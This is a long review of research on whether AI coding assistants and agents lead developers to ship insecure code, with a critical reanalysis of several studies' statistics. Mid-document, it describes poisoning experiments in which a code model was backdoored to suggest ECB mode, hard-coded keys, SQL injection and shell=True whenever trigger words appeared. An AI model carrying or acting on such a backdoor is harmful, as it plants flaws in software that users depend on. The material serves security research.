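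The average hides differences between individual flaws. Nearly everyone left the application open to cross-site request forgery, so that flaw could show little difference between the groups, but insecure password storage was less than half as common with Gemini. Jost and colleagues didn't test the flaws separately. A rough calculation from their counts gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the password gap, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is the largest of five gaps, picked out afterwards. The password gap is still more worth following up than the average.

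Programming experience did have a statistically significant effect, and Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace it, but their results don't support this. In their statistical model, about five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23% (or 43%, according to their text), while paid Gemini raised them by 54% compared with no AI. The estimate for Gemini is larger but less precise, which is why it wasn't statistically significant. The correlation between experience and score was also weak, at 0.2. Gemini may well be no substitute for experience, but showing that would require comparing the two effects directly.

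### What the Gemini study could have missed

A non-significant result means that chance could explain the difference between the groups, so their code may still have differed in security. For free Gemini, the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 12% lower odds of avoiding a flaw to 93% higher. That range includes a slight harm, no effect and a substantial benefit, but it makes a harm as large as the one in the study by Perry and colleagues look unlikely for this tool and task.

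To show that two groups write about equally secure code, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then test whether the true difference is smaller. Sandoval and colleagues did this with a 10% margin, while Jost and colleagues tested only whether the groups differed.

They planned the study to detect a medium-sized one. The measure they used is

f = σₘ / σ,

where σₘ is the standard deviation of the group averages and σ is the typical standard deviation of scores within a group. With 159 people, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an f of 0.25. Scores within a group varied by about 1.04 points, so if one group's average lies midway between the other two, an f of 0.25 means a gap of about 0.64 points between the best and worst groups.

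Only 138 programs worked, which raises the detectable gap to about 0.7 points. The observed gap was 0.45 points, and if that were the true difference, a study of this size would produce a statistically significant result less than half the time.

The exclusions may also have biased the results. Of the 189 developers, the researchers removed seven from the group without AI for using it, and 14 from the free group and nine from the paid group for using no AI or the wrong tool. This makes sense for comparing people who followed the rules, but people who break a rule probably differ from those who keep it. The seven who used AI may have been struggling, in which case removing them made the group without AI look better than it was. The developers who ignored Gemini may have been confident enough to work without it.

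Some hypothetical scores illustrate how much this could matter. If the seven had all written working programs that scored 1, the average without AI would fall from 1.81 to about 1.7, and the gap with the paid Gemini group would widen to about 0.55 points. If their programs had scored 3, the gap would shrink to 0.3. The usual safeguard is to repeat the analysis with all participants, including the rule-breakers, counted in their assigned groups.

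The researchers counted only working programs, which filtered the groups again. They scored 78% of the developers assigned to work without AI, 61% of those assigned to free Gemini and 81% of those assigned to the paid version. They also relied on participants to disclose which tools they used. Any undisclosed AI users who remained in the no-AI group would have made the groups more alike.

### Password storage with and without a reminder

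Yardim and colleagues reused the registration task from the password studies at Bonn and randomly divided participants into four groups. One group got no special instructions, another had to use an AI tool of their choice, a third had to store passwords securely, and the last had to do both. The groups that weren't required to use AI were still allowed to.

The research began in 2023 with a laboratory study of 21 students, only eight of whom got the registration page to store anything. Four of the five students given both instructions stored hashed passwords, as did one of the six given only the security instruction. None of the five without instructions had a working solution, so the study provides little evidence about that group.

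The second study, in 2024, had 80 freelancers with an average of nearly seven years of Java experience. The researchers scored the code out of seven, as in the earlier password studies. They then asked anyone who had submitted unprotected passwords to store them securely, and allowed them to submit again. The table leaves out one person in each of the first two groups whose code didn't work.

| Instructions | Hashed passwords at first | First average score | Final average score |
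|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 19 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 2 of 19 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 16 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 14 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The security instruction made a large and significant difference with or without the instruction to use AI. It also helped when it came later. In the two groups that hadn't been told about security at the start, 32 people got a follow-up request, and 28 of them then stored hashed passwords. Evidently, most of these developers could store passwords securely but hadn't thought it was part of the task. Before AI assistants became popular, Naiakshina and colleagues also found that significantly fewer freelancers protected passwords without a security instruction, so assistants don't seem to have made much difference to this pattern.

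The effect of AI is less clear. Yardim and colleagues say that telling people to use it did not weaken the effect of the security instruction, but scores were lower with the AI instruction in both comparisons (0.3 against 1.3, and 3.3 against 4.0). Neither drop was significant, though with 20 people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate harm. Only 70% of the people told to use AI reported using it, and 45% of the others also did.

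Yardim and colleagues also compared AI users with non-users. In the group with both instructions, the 13 users averaged 4.6 on their first submission and the seven non-users averaged 0.9, a significant difference. They take this as evidence that AI helps when it comes with the right instructions. But the seven non-users had ignored one instruction, and six of them ignored the other too, so they may not have read the task carefully.

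The group told only to store passwords securely offers a fairer comparison, because its members could work without AI and still follow their instructions. In that group, the 11 AI users averaged 4.2 and the nine non-users averaged 3.7. In the two groups without a security instruction, three of 20 AI users hashed the passwords at first, compared with three of 18 non-users. On these figures, using AI made little difference to whether people protected the passwords, while being told to protect them made a large difference.

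### Why the studies disagree

The tools changed a lot between the first study and the last. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 36% of people with the assistant left their code open to SQL injection, more than in the group without it. With Gemini the figure was 7% or 14%, less than in the group without AI. The tasks and languages differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they agree with Veracode's tests, in which recent models usually avoid SQL injection. Models still do badly on cross-site scripting in those tests, and Gemini didn't clearly help developers avoid it. An assistant's effect on security probably depends on which flaws the task makes likely, and an average across all flaws will depend on which ones the researchers picked.

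Programming language might explain some of the rest. The two studies that used only C found no clear effect, and in the study by Perry and colleagues, the assisted group did worse on every task except the one in C. This may be because the early model was so poor at C, often answering in JavaScript or Go, that nobody copied its output directly. Difficulty matters too, though not in a simple way. Perry and colleagues set short exercises, each about one security decision, so a single bad suggestion could ruin an answer, whereas in a longer program it would affect only one decision among many.

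Telling people that security matters doesn't by itself explain why the studies disagree, because Perry, Asare and Jost and their colleagues all did so and got three different results. But the wording may matter. Jost and colleagues asked for attention to security in general, and the average program still had about three of the five flaws. Yardim and colleagues specifically mentioned the passwords, and most people protected them. The coding agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested also needed a reminder that mentioned the specific danger.

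The scores measure different things. Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line, Asare and colleagues measured the share of possible flaws avoided, and Yardim and colleagues rated the quality of one security measure. A freelancer who switched from an unsalted hash to a good one would gain about four points on Yardim and colleagues' scale and at most one on Jost and colleagues' scale.

Some of the studies also scored only code that worked, which could make an assistant look worse than it is. If an assistant helps weaker programmers finish, their code is scored, while similar programmers who fail to finish without one are left out. In the shopping-list study, the assisted students produced 204 functions that compiled and the others produced 139.

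None of the five studies tested a coding agent that edits files by itself. Participants had to accept or copy each piece of code, which gave them at least a chance to notice a flaw.

### What went with secure code

The security instruction is the best-supported influence on secure work, because Yardim and colleagues assigned it at random. The other possible influences are traits and habits participants already had, so something else could explain why they were associated with secure code.

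Experience had a modest effect on code security in the Gemini study, but earlier work on passwords by Naiakshina and colleagues found no significant effect of years of Java experience. Security experience looks even less reliable as a predictor. In Perry and colleagues' combined results, people who had taken a security class did better. In the Gemini study, people with security experience scored slightly lower than those without (1.95 against 2.20), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

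In the study by Perry and colleagues, people who gave secure answers tended to trust the assistant less. On the task about opening files, people with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for people with insecure answers. However, only four people in the assisted group answered that task securely, and they gave their ratings afterwards. They may have come to distrust the assistant because they caught it making a mistake, rather than having been careful because they already distrusted it.

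Distrusting an assistant does little good if developers don't check its code. Of the 21 students in the laboratory study, 14 said they didn't trust AI suggestions about security, but only two checked every snippet before using it. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, so the people who succeeded had usually done much of the work themselves.

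Participants also tended to write better code when they made more precise requests, such as describing the task, supplying the first line of a function or asking for small helper functions. They did worse when they used the assistant's last answer as their next request, which can carry over a flaw from that answer. Participants asked for security in only 1% of requests.

Two students in the laboratory study show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a slow hash function that adds a salt automatically, to both students. They wanted to avoid the external library it needed, so they asked for an alternative, and both got a worse answer. One had asked earlier for a random salt and received code with a fast hash and a salt, which scored five out of seven. The other had asked only how to hash a password and received code with a fast hash and no salt, which scored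 two.

### Confidence and what developers say about themselves

The claim that assistants make developers overconfident usually comes from Perry and colleagues. On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did, although their answers were mostly less secure. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, the average security rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. One participant wrote, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

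Developers in the Gemini study were overconfident whether or not they used AI. They rated the security of their code at 5.2 out of seven without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini, and 5.5 with paid Gemini, but their programs avoided only about two flaws in five. Gemini added little, if anything, to their overconfidence. Participants trusted both versions about equally, although two said they trusted the paid one more because it cost money.

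Misunderstandings can produce the same false confidence. About half of the freelancers in Yardim and colleagues' study misunderstood something about password storage. Several submitted passwords that were only encoded in Base64 and turned down the chance to revise because they believed the passwords were already safe.

Developers' own explanations of how they work may be unreliable. In the Gemini study, 11 people said they used their experience to check what Gemini wrote, and Jost and colleagues suggest that this may be why experienced developers did better. But the researchers saw only the finished code and the survey answers, so they couldn't tell who had checked. Yardim and colleagues told 40 freelancers to store passwords securely, and 31 of them said they would have done so anyway. Of the 19 freelancers who got no instructions, four stored passwords securely.

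## Developers given a deliberately insecure assistant

When a developer writes secure code with an ordinary assistant, it's often unclear whether they rejected a bad suggestion or never got one. Two research teams reduced this uncertainty by building assistants that recommended particular flaws and recording what developers did. Their experiments come closest to directly measuring the adoption rate, the share of cases in which a developer keeps recommended insecure code in the finished work.

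### Three tasks and four planted flaws

Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies. They averaged ten years of programming experience. Ten worked with a poisoned completion tool, ten with a poisoned generation tool, and ten without any AI tool. All 30 could search the web.

The researchers asked the participants to imagine that they were building a real application and gave them partly written Python code for three tasks. They didn't reveal that the study was about security or that the tools were poisoned. They asked for security only in the encryption task.

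| Task | What the poisoned tools suggested | A safe alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt users' social security numbers | A fixed key written into the code | A key generated at random |
| (same task) | ECB mode | A stronger mode, such as GCM |
| Fetch the records of students with a given major | A query built by joining strings | A parameterised query |
| Find the IP address of a domain name | Running the lookup with `shell=True` | Leaving that setting off |

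The fixed key was a random-looking string of letters and digits, but every copy of the program would have contained the same one. The setting `shell=True` passes the whole command to the operating system's shell, which makes command injection possible.

Both tools ran on a 6.1-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, the open model used in the TrojanPuzzle experiments. The researchers poisoned it so that the flaws appeared when a request contained "sql query", `AES.new` or `subprocess`. Participants could hardly avoid these triggers. The instructions for the domain lookup said to use Python's `subprocess` module. A real attacker would have to guess which words people will use, so the experiment measures what happens once an attack has largely succeeded in reaching developers.

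The researchers read every finished program. They counted a planted flaw as adopted if the vulnerable code came from the tool's suggestion, and recorded vulnerabilities from any other source separately. They also tested the programs, and all of them worked except one encryption program from the group without a tool.

### How many people kept the flaws

| Flaw | Completion: vulnerable | Completion: planted flaw kept | Generation: vulnerable | Generation: planted flaw kept | No tool: vulnerable |
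|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All four combined | 24 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 16 of 38 |

Between 70% and 90% of developers using the generation tool kept the planted flaw, depending on the flaw, compared with 30% to 40% of those using completion. In the completion group, 11 of the 24 vulnerabilities didn't come from the tool.

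Oh and colleagues report p-values below 0.0005 for the differences. These p-values are too small because the tests treated the 118 results as if each came from a different person, when they came from 30 people. Someone who pastes in the tool's encryption code without reading it will probably treat the database query the same way, and one pasted snippet can contain both the fixed key and ECB mode.

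The difference between the two tools remains when each person is counted only once. Seven of the ten people with the generation tool kept all four planted flaws, while nobody with the completion tool kept more than three. A split that uneven would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. The evidence that completion users wrote less secure code than people without a tool is much weaker, and chance could easily explain that difference.

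The individual percentages are also imprecise. An adoption rate of 80% in a group of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. Most developers in this situation would probably keep the flaw, but the group is too small to show that 80% would.

### What developers did with the suggestions

People using the generation tool typically typed a short request, such as "Generate AES encryption", and skimmed the answer. In interviews, they said they had mainly looked at the code's logic. They submitted the program if it produced the expected output, and none of the four planted flaws prevents that.

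Four of the ten developers weren't confident that they understood their own code, and all four kept every planted flaw. All ten rated the domain lookup "very easy", but seven left it open to command injection.

Three people in the group rejected at least one suggestion. One of them didn't use the tool for the domain lookup because she had noticed during the database task that its answer stopped her from considering other solutions. In the encryption task, she replaced ECB with a stronger mode but kept the fixed key, which was also insecure.

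Another participant rejected the suggestions for two tasks because he doubted that the tool was reliable, which happened to protect him from two planted flaws. He was worried about whether the code would run, and said he would have been "totally okay with using the suggested code" if he had known that the tool worked. Current agents usually write working code, so a developer with this attitude would probably have little reason to reject it.

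Most people with the completion tool began by searching the web. Five of them pasted complete examples into their programs, which didn't trigger the tool's suggestions. Three others read an example on a web page and typed it in. They saw some suggestions but often ignored them because they already knew what they wanted to write. These habits kept out the tool's planted flaws, but not flaws in the code people found online. Four of the five who pasted code ended up with at least one vulnerability in their programs that the tool hadn't suggested.

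The 30% to 40% for completion therefore includes people who never saw the flaw, so it combines the first two factors in the formula for released flaws. If, hypothetically, only half the group had seen each planted suggestion, the adoption rate among those who did would be 60% to 80%, close to the rate for generation. Completion users may have been less likely to see the flaw but no more careful when they did.

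Oh and colleagues conclude that completion tools are less susceptible to poisoning. This was true in their experiment, but it depended on developers getting their first draft from a web page. Someone who starts by asking an assistant or an agent for the whole function works much more like the generation group.

Developers accepted the tool's suggestions more readily when something had gone wrong. One participant had chosen CBC, a mode that hides the patterns ECB leaves visible, and then got an unrelated error because he hadn't finished writing a method call. While he was trying to fix it, the tool suggested ECB, and he accepted. When he got another error, about the length of his key, he accepted the planted key as well. "I wasn't up for figuring out the key length", he explained. The Android developers who pasted in an empty certificate check were probably in a similar position.

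### Twelve security specialists

The developer who accepted ECB while fixing an error was one of 12 participants who worked in cybersecurity. The researchers placed four of these specialists in each group. The table shows their results summed across the four flaws.

| Group and measure | Specialists | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Generation: planted flaws kept | 11 of 16 (69%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
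| Completion: planted flaws kept | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| No tool: vulnerable results | 9 of 16 (56%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |

The specialists did somewhat better than the others with the generation tool and worse in the other two groups. With only four specialists per group, one person can change these percentages considerably, so the table doesn't show that specialists do worse. Still, none of the eight specialists who had a tool used a secure key, so having a few specialists on a team is probably not enough protection.

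Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. In the interviews, most of the specialists already knew about problems such as SQL injection, and some had guessed the study was about security. But most weren't familiar with secure encryption practice, and they said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available. "I'm so rushed to finish the solution", one of them said.

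One specialist tried to secure everything. He or she repeatedly asked the generation tool for safer code and replaced the joined-up query with a parameterised one. For the encryption key, this participant tried hashing the current time, ran into errors, and fell back on the planted key. (A key made from the time would also have been a poor choice, because an attacker can guess roughly when a program created it.)

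The same participant blocked two special characters in the domain lookup but kept `shell=True`. Oh and colleagues counted the result as secure, but the filter shown in their paper lets semicolons through, and a semicolon can also separate two commands on Linux. Counting the result as vulnerable would raise the number of generation users who left the lookup vulnerable from seven to eight out of ten. Turning off `shell=True` is a better defence than a filter because the developer doesn't have to think of every dangerous character.

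Programming experience made no clear difference either. Three of the 16 developers with at least four years of experience used a secure key, compared with four of the 13 with less. Oh and colleagues remark that the less experienced developers appeared to write more secure code, but the gap is too small to mean much, and they found no significant correlation between experience and the success of the attacks.

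### How much harm the poisoning added

Ninety percent of people with the poisoned generation tool adopted the injectable database query it planted, but 90% of people without a tool also wrote an injectable query, so most of the tool's users would probably have written something equally unsafe without it. One person without a tool wrote a safe query after changing the code several times to get rid of errors, and said this "unintentionally made it secure".

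Participants were also more confident that they understood this code than the code for the other tasks, because most of them use databases at work. Across the three groups, 26 of the 30 queries were open to SQL injection.

The results were very different for encryption, where ECB appeared in eight of ten programs written with the generation tool and only one of nine written without a tool. Good advice on this task happened to be available online. Four people without a tool found the same page, whose example used a random key and a strong mode called EAX, and others said the library's official documentation recommended EAX.

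In the domain lookup, eight of the ten people without a tool wrote safe code because Python leaves the `shell` setting off by default, and none of the eight had considered the setting. The poisoned tool switched it on for people who would have been safe without the tool. So the attack did the most damage where developers who didn't think about security would otherwise have used a good example or a safe default.

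Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the poisoning, because no group used an unpoisoned version of the tools. The generation group differed from the group without a tool both because it had a tool that wrote code and because that tool was poisoned. An unpoisoned tool might sometimes have suggested ECB too, as one of the autocomplete models that Schuster and colleagues tested did before they poisoned it.

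If a clean version of the tool had shown ECB to half the group, 80% of those people had kept it, and the rest had behaved like developers without a tool, about 46% of the group would have used ECB. Poisoning would then account for only half of the 69-point gap between 80% and 11%, and using the tool at all would account for the other half. The share shown ECB is invented here, and measuring it would require a group that used the clean version.

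The experiment could also understate the harm from poisoning. Current models usually avoid SQL injection on simple tasks, so a developer with a clean assistant would often get a safe query without asking for one. Poisoning would remove that protection. Comparing the poisoned tool with no tool can't measure this loss, because people without a tool wrote the unsafe query anyway.

The experiment is better evidence about how often developers adopt insecure suggestions than about poisoning. The participants didn't know anyone had tampered with the tools, and a suggestion to use ECB looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a bad tutorial in the training data. The adoption rates should therefore apply about equally well to ordinary bad suggestions of the same kind.

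These results may not apply as well to real work. The participants received $12 and knew that nobody would use their programs, which might have made them less careful than usual. On the other hand, each task needed only a few lines of code. A developer who receives several hundred lines from a current assistant has far more to read and can more easily miss a single setting.

### Trust in a survey and behaviour in the laboratory

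Before the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people about AI coding tools. About 90% were students, though most had done some paid programming. Respondents said they trusted code completion much more than code generation.

| How often respondents trust the code | Completion | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Always or often | 50.8% | 12.2% |
| Never or rarely | 8.4% | 36.6% |

In the laboratory, developers kept planted flaws from the generation tool about two and a half times as often as those from the completion tool. People said they trusted the generation tool more, but it was more likely to get a flaw into their code.

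The use of different participants in the survey and the experiment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the full-time developers in the survey also preferred completion. Respondents may have had a different kind of tool in mind. When asked which completion tools they used, 81% named IntelliSense, a feature of Microsoft's VS Code editor best known for listing the functions available in a library. Some respondents trusted completion because they believed its suggestions came from official documentation, which is a sensible reason to trust a list of function names but not code from a language model.

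People can also distrust a tool and still use its code. Respondents' complaints about code generation were mostly that the code had bugs or didn't do what they wanted, which a developer can check by running the program. Only three respondents mentioned security as a reason to distrust either kind of tool. People in the laboratory also checked whether the code worked and kept it if it did.

About 82% of respondents reported some security experience, but only 8.4% found both problems when the researchers showed them two pieces of code, one with a badly handled key and the other with a flaw in its AES encryption. People who reported security experience trusted the tools significantly more than those who didn't, but scores on the quiz had no significant relationship with trust. Feeling qualified to catch mistakes may make people more willing to accept a tool's code, whether or not they can catch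 them.

In a follow-up email, the researchers asked what respondents knew about poisoning attacks, and 91.9% of those who replied were unfamiliar with them. Oh and colleagues don't say how many people replied. At least 37 must have, since no smaller number of replies can produce that percentage, but they could have been a small part of the original 238. People who answer a follow-up email may also be more interested in the subject than the rest.

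Teaching developers about poisoning would probably help less than expected from the 91.9% figure. Developers can reject ECB if they know it is unsafe, whether or not they have heard of poisoning, but they can't identify the insecure suggestion just by knowing about poisoning.

### Warnings about an assistant that recommended MD5

If developers keep bad suggestions because they aren't thinking about security, a warning should help. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina, 2025) tested this with 76 freelance developers who had to write code for storing passwords. In three of the experiment's four conditions, developers worked with an imitation of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to recommend the outdated hash function MD5.

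The researchers tried three kinds of help: prompts to think about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion could be insecure, and the password storage guidelines published by OWASP and NIST. All three made developers more aware of security. But 32% of the developers who were warned about insecure suggestions still accepted a weak one. They mistakenly believed it was secure and were often confident in their choice.

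The 32% probably represents very few people. If the 76 participants were split into four equal groups and only one group got the notice, 32% would be six of 19 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 54%.

This also doesn't mean that the warnings failed. Their effect depends on how many people would have accepted the same suggestion without one. A warning that lowers acceptance to 32% prevents nearly two-thirds of the bad choices if 90% would otherwise have accepted the suggestion, but only a fifth if 40% would have. The rates from Oh and colleagues can't serve as that baseline, because their participants had other tasks and a different tool.

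The developers' confidence is the best clue to why a warning might not be enough. A general warning may prompt developers to check the code, but they will find the flaw only if they know what makes it insecure. MD5 turns a password into an unreadable string, and the login page works, so someone who thinks secure storage just means not saving the password as plain text would conclude that the code is already secure.

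This misunderstanding is older than AI assistants. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues hired freelancers to write a registration system, and some had to resubmit because they had stored passwords as plain text. According to MacSurfer's *Study shows programmers will take the easy way out*, MD5 was the most common method, used in 10 of the 43 solutions. Only 12 used either of the two methods the article describes as secure. An assistant that recommends MD5 therefore confirms what many developers already believe, and a warning has to overcome both the assistant's advice and their own opinion.

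The failure rate after a warning may not be unusual. Before AI assistants were common, 32% of the freelancers whom Danilova and colleagues told to store passwords securely also handed in insecure code. The two figures match by coincidence, since the tasks differed and the figures count different things (some people who rejected the assistant's MD5 may have written something else that was insecure). Still, both results suggest that a sizeable minority of freelancers get password storage wrong even when told to take care, with or without a bad assistant.

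Researchers could distinguish people who overlook a flaw from those who look at it and judge it safe. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a suitable method, used in a study of 44 developers working with ordinary Copilot. The developers rated the security of their solution after each task, and the researchers compared these ratings with the mistakes they found in the code. They also read the developers' requests to Copilot for signs that they had considered security. Making the same comparison for a planted flaw would help researchers decide what kind of warning is worth giving.

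A developer who overlooked MD5 may need only a reminder to check. A follow-up request was enough for most of the freelancers in the study by Yardim and her co-authors. But a developer who believes MD5 is safe needs to be told that it isn't, preferably with the name of a better function. An assistant that flags its own MD5 code and suggests bcrypt instead would meet both needs, provided nobody has tampered with it. A poisoned assistant can't be relied on to flag the flaw, so the warning would have to come from a separate program, such as a scanner with a rule against MD5.

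## What gets reviewed and what reaches real projects

Most developers in the laboratory kept the insecure code that a poisoned code generation tool gave them, but nobody was going to use their programs or review them afterwards. At work, developers have more at stake, and a colleague may read the code before release. It's hard to find out how much of the code reviewers read, because an approval leaves much the same record whether or not they read it.

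### What developers say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). (This is a different team from the one behind the Last Secure Code Benchmark.) In the survey, 56% said they inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent added and removed. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

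Agents also ask permission to act, and some actions leave no trace in the finished code. The survey asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading passwords and keys, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet. Of the 105 people who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but groups of about 100 people could also be too small to detect a real one.

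The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one of the seven kinds of action with little review, so it sounds worse than it is. Across all respondents, the share who did so for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is also sensible. A quick approval is riskier when the action brings in outside material, such as a web page with planted instructions.

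People who inspected diffs were more careful with four of the more dangerous kinds of action. But 70% of people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more.

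The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn, then used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, to reach developers outside North America. They received 583 submissions and removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplicates and failed attention checks, 251 more because the respondent finished too quickly, and seven after reading suspicious answers by hand. One of those seven contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

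The researchers excluded 251 submissions from the social media channel that took less than 13 minutes, a cutoff they set after noticing that completion times there fell into two groups. This probably removed many bots and careless respondents, along with some honest people who work fast. The main results went in the same direction in both channels, which is reassuring, but the sample consists of volunteers who currently use agents.

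These figures are self-reported. Respondents decided for themselves what "carefully" meant, and the researchers didn't ask who had approved certain actions in advance through their settings. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the 56% figure for inspecting diffs may be too high, and the 61% figure for approving actions without close review may be too low.

### Records of automatic approval

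Product records aren't skewed by people giving flattering answers about themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code records to show how often people let the agent run without approving each action. According to the summary in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40%.

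Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as the rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Perhaps many of them had stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. That would catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but probably not one that leaves out a permission check without mentioning it.

Approval records don't show whether people review less code as they gain experience, because a developer can let an agent work undisturbed and then read the whole diff. The increase may also overstate how much individual users changed their habits, since only those who liked the product enough to stay reach 750 sessions. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

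That default has since changed. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several individual and team plans start in Claude Code's automatic mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users in the earlier records had to choose automatic approval. Many now get it by default, so a higher rate would be weaker evidence of how much they trust the agent.

### Security changes that agents propose

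On GitHub, contributors usually propose a change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge or turn down. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent proposes a change meant to improve security. They started with 33,596 pull requests from five agents in 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars. A keyword search found 2,598 that might concern security, and they confirmed by hand that 1,293 did. Most of these add security features or fix flaws, so the study examines how people treat agents' security work and doesn't measure how often agents introduce vulnerabilities.

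Maintainers had merged 61.5% of the 1,130 security pull requests that were no longer open, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The median time from opening to closing was 3.9 hours for security pull requests and about seven minutes for the others. Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine security changes more closely.

The results for each agent make that look doubtful.

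| Agent | Pull requests | Share about security | Merged, security | Merged, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% |

Codex opened about two-thirds of all pull requests, and maintainers merged most of them, but very few were about security. Codex therefore raises the average merge rate for other work much more than for security work. Weighting each agent's gap by its number of security pull requests gives a difference of about 4 percentage points instead of 16. The comparison of times probably has the same problem. Developers start Codex themselves, so the person who merges its work minutes later may well be the one who asked for it.

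For a comparison with people, Siddiq and colleagues cite a study of 157 projects by Watanabe and others. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of those written by people. They merged 54.9% of Claude Code's accepted pull requests without revision, compared with 58.5% of people's. These figures cover all kinds of work, so they don't show whether reviewers are stricter with agents on security.

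Merge rates and waiting times are weak measures of scrutiny. A pull request that stays open for four hours may have been reviewed for only one minute. Maintainers also reject changes that are badly written, too large or no longer needed, and in this study rejection was more closely associated with complexity and wordiness than with security topics. Rejection can also be the less safe outcome, because turning down a good vulnerability fix leaves the flaw in place until somebody else repairs it. Maintainers merged only 53.9% of the agents' vulnerability fixes.

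### Flaws in public projects

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, by Fu and colleagues, was an early audit of AI-written code in real projects. It examined Copilot snippets in public repositories and also tested scanner feedback. Auditing such code went further than asking a tool to complete prepared exercises, because somebody had chosen to keep the code. However, the study dates from when Copilot mostly completed lines and functions.

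Schreiber and Tippe later analysed 7,703 files in public GitHub projects that could be attributed to AI tools. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness, and the rates were highest in Python. The overall rate is far below the failure rates on security benchmarks, which include only risky tasks. The 12.1% alone doesn't show whether people would have written safer code.

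*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares the same 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 written by people. The human pull requests came from projects that agents also worked on and from the same months (December 2024 to July 2025). A program searched 1.35 million added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for patterns that often indicate one of eight flaws, such as a password written into the code or a database query built by joining strings.

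The program found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Hard-coded passwords and keys accounted for much of the difference, appearing in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the people's. The agents' rates ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, but Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so it had much more code in which a pattern could appear. Its 9.5% was also only about 23 pull requests. Per line of code, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

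These results are evidence against the idea that agents fill projects with obvious security mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about subtle ones. A pattern search can find a dangerous line of code but not a missing protection, and several of the agents' worst failures in tests involved missing protections, as in a server that reads any file a user names. The count also seems to include proposals that maintainers rejected, so it isn't limited to code that reached a project.

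Developers decide which tasks to give an agent, too. If they keep the delicate work for themselves, agents will look safer than they are. Kraishan also found that developers undid 6.1% of Codex's merged changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. But developers can undo a change for any reason, and they won't undo one because of a vulnerability that nobody has found yet.

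The human group may not be purely human either. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human-written in the collection that Kraishan used. Of these, 5.0% contained explicit signs of an agent. Others may have contained AI-written code with no sign of it.

### Tracing a published vulnerability to a tool

Some flaws survive review, reach released software and end up in a public database, where each usually gets an identifier called a CVE. Georgia Tech's security laboratory, SSLab, runs the *Vibe Security Radar* to find the ones that AI coding tools introduced. Its snapshot for 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026 lists 78 such flaws, 43 of them high or critical in severity. In one case linked to Claude Code, someone who hadn't logged in to an application called MyTube could register a passkey and gain administrator powers.

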